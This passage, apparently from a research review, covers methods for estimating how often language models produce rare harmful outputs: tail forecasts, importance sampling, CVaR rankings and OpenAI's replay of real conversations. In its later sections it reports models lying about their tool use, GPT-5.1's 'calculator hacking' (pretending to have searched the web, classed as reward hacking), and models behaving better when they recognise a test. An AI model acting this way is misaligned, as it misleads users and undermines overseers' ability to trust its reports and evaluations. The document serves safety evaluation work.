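| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | 50 | 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal method fits a curve to ordinary queries, which make up nearly all of the sample, and assumes extreme queries follow the same curve. Its forecasts were too low more than twice as often, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

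Although 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22, probably because the ten highest scores then come from the top 1% of queries instead of the top 10%.

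Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average factor of six to seven, compared with several thousand for the log-normal method. The difference is so large because a moderate error in the size of the extreme probabilities causes a huge error in the estimate of how many cross a fixed threshold.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on actual replies, counting a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword that signalled harm. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. This task was easier, since the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and the researchers could only work with probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred replies. When no test query had produced the behaviour more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

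The models were versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 from 2024, several generations behind current ones. The method is harder to apply to newer models because they often write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of a fixed sentence then depends on all the reasoning that might come before it, so one pass through the model is no longer enough to compute it.

### Estimating the risk of a single query

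The forecast can only be as good as the elicitation probabilities it uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities for any reply that a judge would call harmful, rather than for one chosen sentence.

They first showed that testing only one reply per request can miss many harmful outputs. They sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When the models always chose the likeliest next token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The judge's false alarms add up over so many replies, but they probably don't explain most of the result, because the same judge flagged harmful replies to only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo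 3 7B.

To avoid drawing 10,000 replies each time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, as the Michigan researchers did for simulated traffic. They adjust the model's internal activity to make a version that produces harmful replies more often. They sample from this version, then reweight its harmful replies to estimate how often the original model produces them.

With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 directly sampled replies would include no harmful outputs 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy.

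Some of their estimates are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query, but the experiment could not check them because the comparison figures came from 10,000 direct samples. By the rule of three, a query with no failures in 10,000 samples could still have a failure rate as high as three in 10,000. As with simulated traffic, the estimates can also miss kinds of failure that the altered version seldom produces.

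Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. An evaluator who measures one wording very precisely may therefore learn little about the risk for the topic as a whole.

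### Later methods

Several groups published alternatives in 2026, mostly because a good altered model is hard to build. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. It generates many replies in parallel from the original model, pausing at intervals to copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the weight of the reply it came from, so the total weight stays the same.

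Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 1%, and two of them look dangerous. The program makes 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 2%/50 = 0.04%, and keeps 50 of the harmless-looking ones. If five of the dangerous copies become harmful replies and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how the program sorts the partial replies, but poor sorting makes it very noisy. In a test with children's stories that very rarely turned toxic, random sorting gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Sorting by the model's internal activity at first, and later by a toxicity score, worked much better. But at a true rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the better versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the error in a single run was typically larger than the true rate. Angell's method varied more between runs than direct sampling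 would have.

The advantage of sampling from the original model is clearer when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When the old samples were reused, Angell's method gave an estimate 58% too low because its samples were concentrated on the original kind of harm. The best weighted ensemble runs were within about 2% of the true rate. This advantage is useful in practice because developers who compare versions over several years will probably change their definition of harm.

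Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They checked this method on events as rare as one in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation used for training. The events in those tests were appearances of particular tokens in the output of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. A program can check exactly whether a token appears, but this is a much simpler event than a harmful answer.

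Both of these methods need access to the inside of the model. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it to test commercial models. The paper estimates how often randomly generated prompts, which needn't make sense, lead to extremely long replies. A program keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest replies, generates similar prompts, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens after three rounds. Because each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, the estimated probability that a random prompt leads to a reply that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

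That figure applies to random prompts rather than to prompts from customers. Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts with the help of a second model, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They present the results as a common standard for comparing models and say explicitly that these are not rates to expect in use.

The choice between estimators also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several estimators on small models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method performed best or roughly tied for best. When the scoring penalized underestimates more, an older method that tends to overestimate performed best.

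One of the scores they used shows how strong this effect can be. If q is the true probability and r the estimate, the penalty is

q/r − ln(q/r) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably accept that imbalance, but it is less suitable for measuring progress. The older method's overestimates grow as events become rarer, so if an update makes a failure rarer, the method will understate the improvement.

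### Whether an update made failures rarer

An update can lower the risk of the typical query, the risk of the worst queries, or both. The evaluator can measure the change in typical risk directly by comparing the median elicitation probability on a test before and after the update. The worst query in a large deployment is probably not in the test, so the evaluator has to forecast its risk.

The table continues the earlier example with three invented updates. The last column applies the Gumbel-tail formula to the two columns before it.

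| Version | Median query | Riskiest 1% begin at | Riskiest 0.1% begin at | Forecast for one query in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.7% |
| Every query ten times safer | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.28% |
| Only the riskiest 0.1% safer | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.03% |
| All but the riskiest 0.1% safer | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10% |

The second update doesn't change the median but lowers the forecast more than the first does. The third makes nearly every query a hundred times safer and no query more dangerous, yet the forecast rises sixfold. This happens because the update lowers the 1% point but not the 0.1% point, which makes the line steeper, and the formula extrapolates from that steeper line. If the riskiest queries haven't changed, the rise is an artefact. Evaluators should therefore publish the measured points along with the forecast.

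Developers should also be cautious about modest changes. With 1,000 test queries, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 22, so a sixfold fall in the forecast could easily be noise. Using the same queries for both versions would cancel some of the error, provided the developer hasn't trained the new version on them.

Jones and colleagues provide some evidence on how well such forecasts work for comparisons, although they compared two sources of attack queries, not two versions of a model. The forecasts correctly identified the source with the higher worst-query risk 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Where the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

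*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares how often a model fails on a single prompt before and after training. The main example is a model that was trained to write code that compares two passwords or keys securely, but very occasionally writes an insecure comparison. Two thousand replies from each version typically contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand replies.

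For ALE, the researchers reverse the change that training made to each next-token probability, going past the old version until failures are common. At 4.5 steps beyond the old version, 124 of 1,024 replies (12%) failed. They use the probabilities of those failing replies to estimate how quickly the failure rate is changing at that point. They then assume that the logarithm of the rate keeps changing at the same speed, and extend a straight line back to both versions to estimate their failure rates.

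If each step cut the rate by a factor of six, for example, the old version would fail about 4 times in 100,000 (0.12/6^4.5), and the new one a sixth as often. With a factor of five, the estimates would be about 9 and 2 in 100,000.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, for rates down to a few in 100,000. In one coding task, the improvement between two versions was a factor of 80 by direct sampling and about 50 by ALE's estimates. In another task, ALE's estimate for the updated model was 12% of the measured rate. If the estimate for the old version were right, such an error would make the improvement look about eight times as large as it was.

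Because the extrapolation follows a straight line and the old and new versions are one step apart, the estimated improvement is the change per step measured far from both versions, where failures are common. Reichherzer and colleagues report an extrapolated estimate only when failures become more frequent in the reversed direction. The method can therefore estimate an improvement or give no estimate, but it cannot show that an update made failures more frequent.

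They also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same replies, which doesn't have this restriction. It worked well when failures took a single form. When the model could fail in several ways, the amplified model sometimes didn't produce the failures that mattered, and in the worst case the estimate was 1.3% of the measured rate. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of that rate, so a reader couldn't have detected the error from the interval. A large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to sample directly.

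### When the queries change

Every one of these estimates applies to a particular prompt or a particular mix of prompts.

| Method | Access to the model | Queries the estimate applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many replies | New queries from the same source as the test |
| Angell and colleagues | Full | The exact wording tested, or new queries from the same source |
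| Liu and colleagues | Full | The exact prompt tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Full | The exact prompt tested |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of both versions | The prompt or mix of prompts tested |
| Parulekar and Liu | Full | Random text from a stated distribution |
| Eshra and colleagues | Replies only | Random prompts from a stated generator |

Nobody has yet tested the forecasts on a real change of users. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same 100,000 queries. Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen queries, and their forecasts closely matched the results, but they split the reworded requests at random. Each request had 25 versions, so the first set contained close variants of nearly every request in the second. The second set was also only a little over twice as large as the first, which made this a much easier test than forecasting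 from 1,000 queries to millions.

Real users adapt their queries, so the aggregate risk calculated for ordinary traffic may not apply to them. In the example above, 100 queries drawn at random would have about a 0.01% chance of producing a failure. An attacker who finds the one-in-100,000 query and sends it 100 times would have an 81% chance of success. The model is the same in both cases, but the attacker has changed which queries it receives. An update that lowered only the median would not stop this attacker.

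People often rephrase a question after a refusal, which doesn't require skill or bad intentions. The rewording experiment suggests that rephrasing alone can raise the risk by several orders of magnitude. Testing groups of rewordings would give a better idea of what a persistent user will find.

Jones and colleagues suggest also running the forecast during deployment, on the queries users actually send. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model has come to a failure, and developers could update the forecast as behaviour changes. This would catch a gradual shift in what people ask. It would help less against an attacker who develops a new method elsewhere and then sends a query unlike any the developer has seen.

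## Comparing models by their worst scores

Attack success rates and forecasts of rare failures mostly rely on classifying replies as harmful or harmless. Evaluators can instead give each reply a severity score, with an insult scoring lower than a death threat. They can then compare two models' worst replies without first deciding which scores count as failures.

### Quantiles and CVaR

A quantile is a cut-off in a list of scores sorted from mildest to worst. The 80% quantile is the lowest score that at least 80% of the outputs don't exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the scores beyond a quantile. If Q(t) is the quantile at level t, then

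CVaR at level q = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ Q(t) dt, taken from t = q to t = 1

For a finite set of outputs, this is the average of the worst fraction 1 − q of the scores. Suppose two models answer the same ten requests and a judge scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 10.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
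| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

| | Mean | 80% quantile | CVaR at 80% | Requests with the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The means are equal, but the worst fifth of B's answers are more than twice as severe as the worst fifth of A's. The quantile doesn't reflect this difference because it only marks where the tail begins, so B's worst score could be 5 or 10 without changing it. B also has the lower score on seven of the ten requests, so ranking the models by number of wins would put B first.

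### The proposal to rank models by tail risk

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, proposed ranking language models by CVaR, a measure from finance. To avoid choosing one level, they compared two models at every level. One model dominates another if the average of its worst 10% of scores is at least as high as the other's, and the same holds for the worst 20% and every other fraction up to the whole test. Real models rarely dominate each other completely, so the researchers measured how far each pair departs from dominance and ranked the models on that.

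Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality measures into one score per answer. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came close to last in rankings that gave extra weight to the worst scores, but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic based on how often a model beats the others. The paper concludes that win rates can overrate risky models because they don't measure how badly a model loses. That is a fair criticism of win rates, but it doesn't show that an average score would have been misleading, because Flan-T5 also came close to last in rankings that gave the worst scores no extra weight.

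In a second experiment, on toxic text from five models, giving more weight to the worst scores made almost no difference to the ranking. The choice of text to score had a larger effect. Falcon 40B ranked fourth when the toxicity classifier scored only the model's continuation of a prompt, and second when it scored the prompt as well.

### SHARP

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to social harms. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three other language models, or in two cases the same ones, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The judges' scores on each of these four dimensions run from 0 to 1, and the method for combining the judges leans towards the most severe one. If hᵢ is the combined score on dimension i, the total for an answer is

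L = −Σ ln(1 − hᵢ)

An answer that scores 0.5 on all four dimensions gets a total of 2.8. The CVaR at 95% is the average total over a model's worst 46 prompts.

| Model | Average | CVaR at 95% | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
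| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

Ranking the models by average instead of CVaR only swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap may be due to chance. In the published figures, models whose averages are within 10% of each other differ by at most 13% in CVaR, although Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. They also present the choice between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as one that flips depending on the measure, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both.

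### How much of an improvement came from the worst scores

CVaR is more useful for dividing up an improvement than it was for ranking these models. If a is the fraction of outputs in the tail, then

mean = a × CVaR + (1 − a) × average of the rest

The tail share of a fall in the mean is therefore *a* times the fall in CVaR, divided by the fall in the mean. We can calculate this for two generations of Anthropic's Sonnet model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the SHARP results include both. Abhishek and colleagues also report each answer's total on a scale capped at 1, which ranks the answers in the same order.

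| Scale | Fall in the worst 5% | Fall in the other 95% | Tail share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (L) | 55% | 72% | 37% |
| Capped at 1 | 20% | 60% | 10% |

On both scales, the newer model improved in the tail, but by a smaller percentage than elsewhere. The tail share is nearly four times as large on the logarithmic scale as on the capped scale, for the same answers. The older model's worst answers scored close to the cap and the newer model's not far below it, so the capped scale leaves little room for a difference. The logarithmic scale is also partly arbitrary. The researchers add one millionth to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so a dimension with the maximum score of 1 adds 13.8 to the total.

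The comparison itself calls for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges, so it helped grade its own answers. A model can also get a low harm score by refusing to answer, which SHARP doesn't penalize.

### Whether the shape of the tail adds anything

CVaR measures how bad the worst cases are on average, while the tail index describes how quickly cases become rarer as they get worse. Two models could in principle have the same mean and CVaR but different tail indices. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, looked for such a pair among four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model continued 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

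Zhou estimated each tail index by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold, as traffic researchers do with near misses. Zhou set five checks in advance to guard against false discoveries.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Same mean | The interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
| Same CVaR at 90% | The interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 |
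| Enough data | Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold |
| Good fit | A statistical test doesn't reject the fitted distribution |
| Stability | Moving the threshold by two percentage points changes each index by less than 0.05 |

A pair that met all five conditions would count as different only if the two tail indices were more than 0.10 apart and their intervals didn't overlap. No pair qualified, though three results looked like discoveries during the analysis.

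The earliest result came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of the text. The noise seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Each pilot run had only 100 scores above the threshold, and with so few, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 0.26. The pilot data had passed the test of fit, so passing that test doesn't make up for a small sample.

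Another false positive came from the cap on the scores. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, the four models had tail indices between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But a positive index implies that scores have no upper limit, and Detoxify's can't exceed 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99% quantile changed the index from 1.21 to −1.01, because its highest scores were piled up near the cap. To fix this, Zhou converted each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale, with the 99% threshold, all four models passed the test of fit, and their indices were between −0.18 and 0, which means their tails were not heavy.

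The remaining false positive depended on the threshold. Zhou tried five thresholds on the logit scale, and a pair qualified at only one of them, the 97% quantile, where Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 with intervals that didn't overlap. Qwen's index moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed, so the pair failed the stability check. But the check is strict: by the usual standard errors, roughly half of all pairs would fail it at that threshold by chance, even if the distribution fitted perfectly.

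### How much data a claim about shape needs

Zhou also gives a formula for the number of scores above the threshold that each model needs:

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

Here ξ is the tail index, Δ is the difference to detect, and the constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power. When the index is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 scores per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold keeps the top 5% of scores. With the same threshold, a difference of 0.20 takes about 7,900 prompts per model and one of 0.05 about 126,000.

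These are minimums. Zhou's rule is stricter than the test behind the formula, and in simulations with a true difference of 0.10, it detected the difference only about 46% of the time.

The final comparison had less data than the formula requires. After seeing the results, Zhou moved the threshold to the 99% quantile, the only one at which all four models passed the test of fit. That left about 300 scores per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. Only one of the six pairs, again Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, had matching means and CVaRs. Their indices differed by 0.095, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.25. The study found no difference in shape, but it can't rule out one twice as large as it was designed to detect. Zhou likewise describes the result as a failure to detect an effect, not proof that none exists.

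### A claim that tail shapes do differ

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reaches the opposite conclusion about factual errors. Language models scored 21 open models' answers to 10,000 questions from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented), in half-point steps. Wang then measured how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe, using a slope that seismologists apply to earthquakes. A lower slope means a heavier tail of severe errors. When the scoring followed human ratings, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. That number fell to 31 when the scoring relied on the model judges alone.

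Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both made errors on about 59% of questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. DeepSeek's lower slope implies a more dangerous tail, but Wang's counts give both models about 4,260 errors per million answers at severity 3 or above. At 2.5 or above, DeepSeek had fewer, about 11,000 compared with 18,300. This is probably because the slopes describe different parts of the severity scale. In the full results, Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope to all of its errors but Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or more.

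Larger models had heavier tails with a separately chosen threshold for each model, but lighter tails with a fixed threshold of 1.5 for all of them. Reducing the severity scale from nine levels to five almost completely changed the ranking of models by slope. Counting severe errors was more informative. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly in how often they made errors of severity 3 or above.

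### What a claimed improvement can rest on

A developer who wants to show that a model's worst outputs have become milder can use CVaR with a test of ordinary size. SHARP's 901 prompts were enough to show that the worst 5% of scores fell from one Sonnet model to the other. But outputs in the worst 5% are not very rare, and CVaR can't account for failures too rare to appear in the test.

The evaluator should also calculate CVaR from a full test of each version. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of scoring 10 on any prompt and otherwise scores 0. If the evaluator reruns only the prompts that scored 10, their average score will drop from 10 to about 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

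Showing that the shape of the tail has changed requires tens of thousands of prompts and a scorer that can tell very bad outputs from even worse ones. Detoxify gave 0.9956 to a character's threat of murder, 0.9951 to a football fan's rant and 0.9978 to a description of passengers swearing at a driver. Converting these to logits spreads them out, to 5.4, 5.3 and 6.1, but the description of the swearing passengers still scores highest. Zhou also tried a score with no upper limit, based on how improbable the text was under another model, but the generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit it, and some of the highest scores went to harmless oddities such as stray web code.

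Zhou's negative result covers one toxicity benchmark, four fairly small models and a single well-matched pair, so it is weak evidence about larger models or about harms such as help with weapons. Tail estimates can change considerably with the prompts, as Eshra and colleagues found for extremely long replies. Tail shape may well matter elsewhere. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that forecasts of the worst query, which assume a particular tail shape, were too low for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts from real users. The three sources of error Zhou identified probably apply more widely than the negative result, because small samples, capped scores and arbitrary thresholds are common in evaluations of other harms. It is still unknown whether a real difference would pass the five checks, since Zhou has not yet found one in real data.

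## OpenAI's replay of ordinary conversations

Evaluators usually test language models on prompts chosen to make them fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often the models fail in everyday use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment policy on 21% of a set of difficult prompts but in only 0.06% of its replies to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

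OpenAI estimates everyday rates before a release by replaying past conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. It tried the method in that system card in March 2026 and published a full study in June.

### How the replay works

Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each message, including the current model's reply, and have the candidate model write a new reply.

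An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued. For each known kind, another language model uses fixed instructions to judge whether each reply is a violation. If it finds K violations in N replies, the forecast rate is (K + ½)/(N + 1), where the added half keeps the forecast from being exactly zero. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

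Because the sample is random, each situation counts in proportion to how often it arises. The replay takes the harm formula's exposure term from real use and measures the probability of failure, but it omits severity unless the grader also scores it.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. They tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and nine other behaviours, most of them deceptive. They left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold in those cases.

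### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, for nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three releases, there were 27 changes to predict, and the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. Predictions from the replay had the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), while predictions from the difficult prompts had it in seven (54%).

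Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change there. Without extremism, the replay scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine, both little better than chance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold for the forecast rates. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table below shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The last row adds up all 20 categories, so it counts a reply twice if it falls into two of them.

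| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All 20 categories | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

The replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, and that tripling accounted for more than half of the net increase. It forecast a 1% rise in the total, but the actual rise was 20%. The gap came mainly from underestimating fabricated facts. Extremism rose fivefold but contributed less than 2% of the increase by count. Weighting by severity could make its share much larger.

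Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same would have predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the replay did. Based on the published rates, both methods had a median error of 1.5-fold. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did slightly worse on average on the researchers' main score, which depends mostly on the common behaviours.

In the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay came closer to the new rate than an assumption of no change did in 8. This comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in these categories. Still, developers most need to know about large changes.

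OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in March, before the release, and replaced them in April after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. The March forecasts didn't significantly beat either baseline. The April forecasts significantly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006) but not the assumption of no change. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. The correction raised the p-value to 0.047, and the researchers don't treat the corrected result as confirmation.

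Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. Someone comparing real traffic before and after a new model's release could therefore mistake the effect of a change in users or settings for a safety improvement. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this problem.

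### Calculator hacking

The most encouraging result and the worst error both came from GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, or cheating to score well.

When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Nobody had to write a test for this behaviour in advance, which is an advantage over fixed tests. But it was a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it.

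OpenAI predicted from the replay that calculator hacking would become about six times rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became three times more common. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should reproduce the real rates if the simulation is faithful. They found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

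OpenAI has kept changing the simulation since then. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called it "still experimental" and acknowledged that its biases were sometimes significant. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave median errors of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This tested the simulation but not OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly compare those forecasts with what happened after release.

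The July card also reports no calculator hacking in the simulated GPT-5.6. Given the earlier 21-fold underestimate, this result is good evidence only if the new simulation reproduces the conditions that trigger the behavior.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI says this has already affected alignment evaluation results. Tests of rare dangers are especially prone to this problem because their scenarios are unusual. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replayed ones and with six conventional tests or groups of tests.

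| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how others grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The replay was close to real use on all three measures, though its figures were slightly lower. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens less often in a replay without simulated tools, which may explain the lower figures.

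### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat with five OpenAI models. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024.

For the three models in the main study, forecasts from the public WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Replaying the conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they were more than a year older than the model.

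Sheahan and Carroll report that the average error of predictions from WildChat was about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tool use and long tasks than for the rest. A few very large errors must account for most of that average, because 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and 3% are just a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts each. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Ordinary chats might therefore predict behaviour in dangerous situations, but the agreement could have other explanations. Sheahan and Carroll point out that common failures, such as poor handling of uncertainty, might drive much of Petri's overall score.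 If so, a test designed for rare scenarios would mostly measure typical performance. Newer models may also do better on both tests, which would produce similar rankings even if the tests measured different things.

### Failures too rare for the sample

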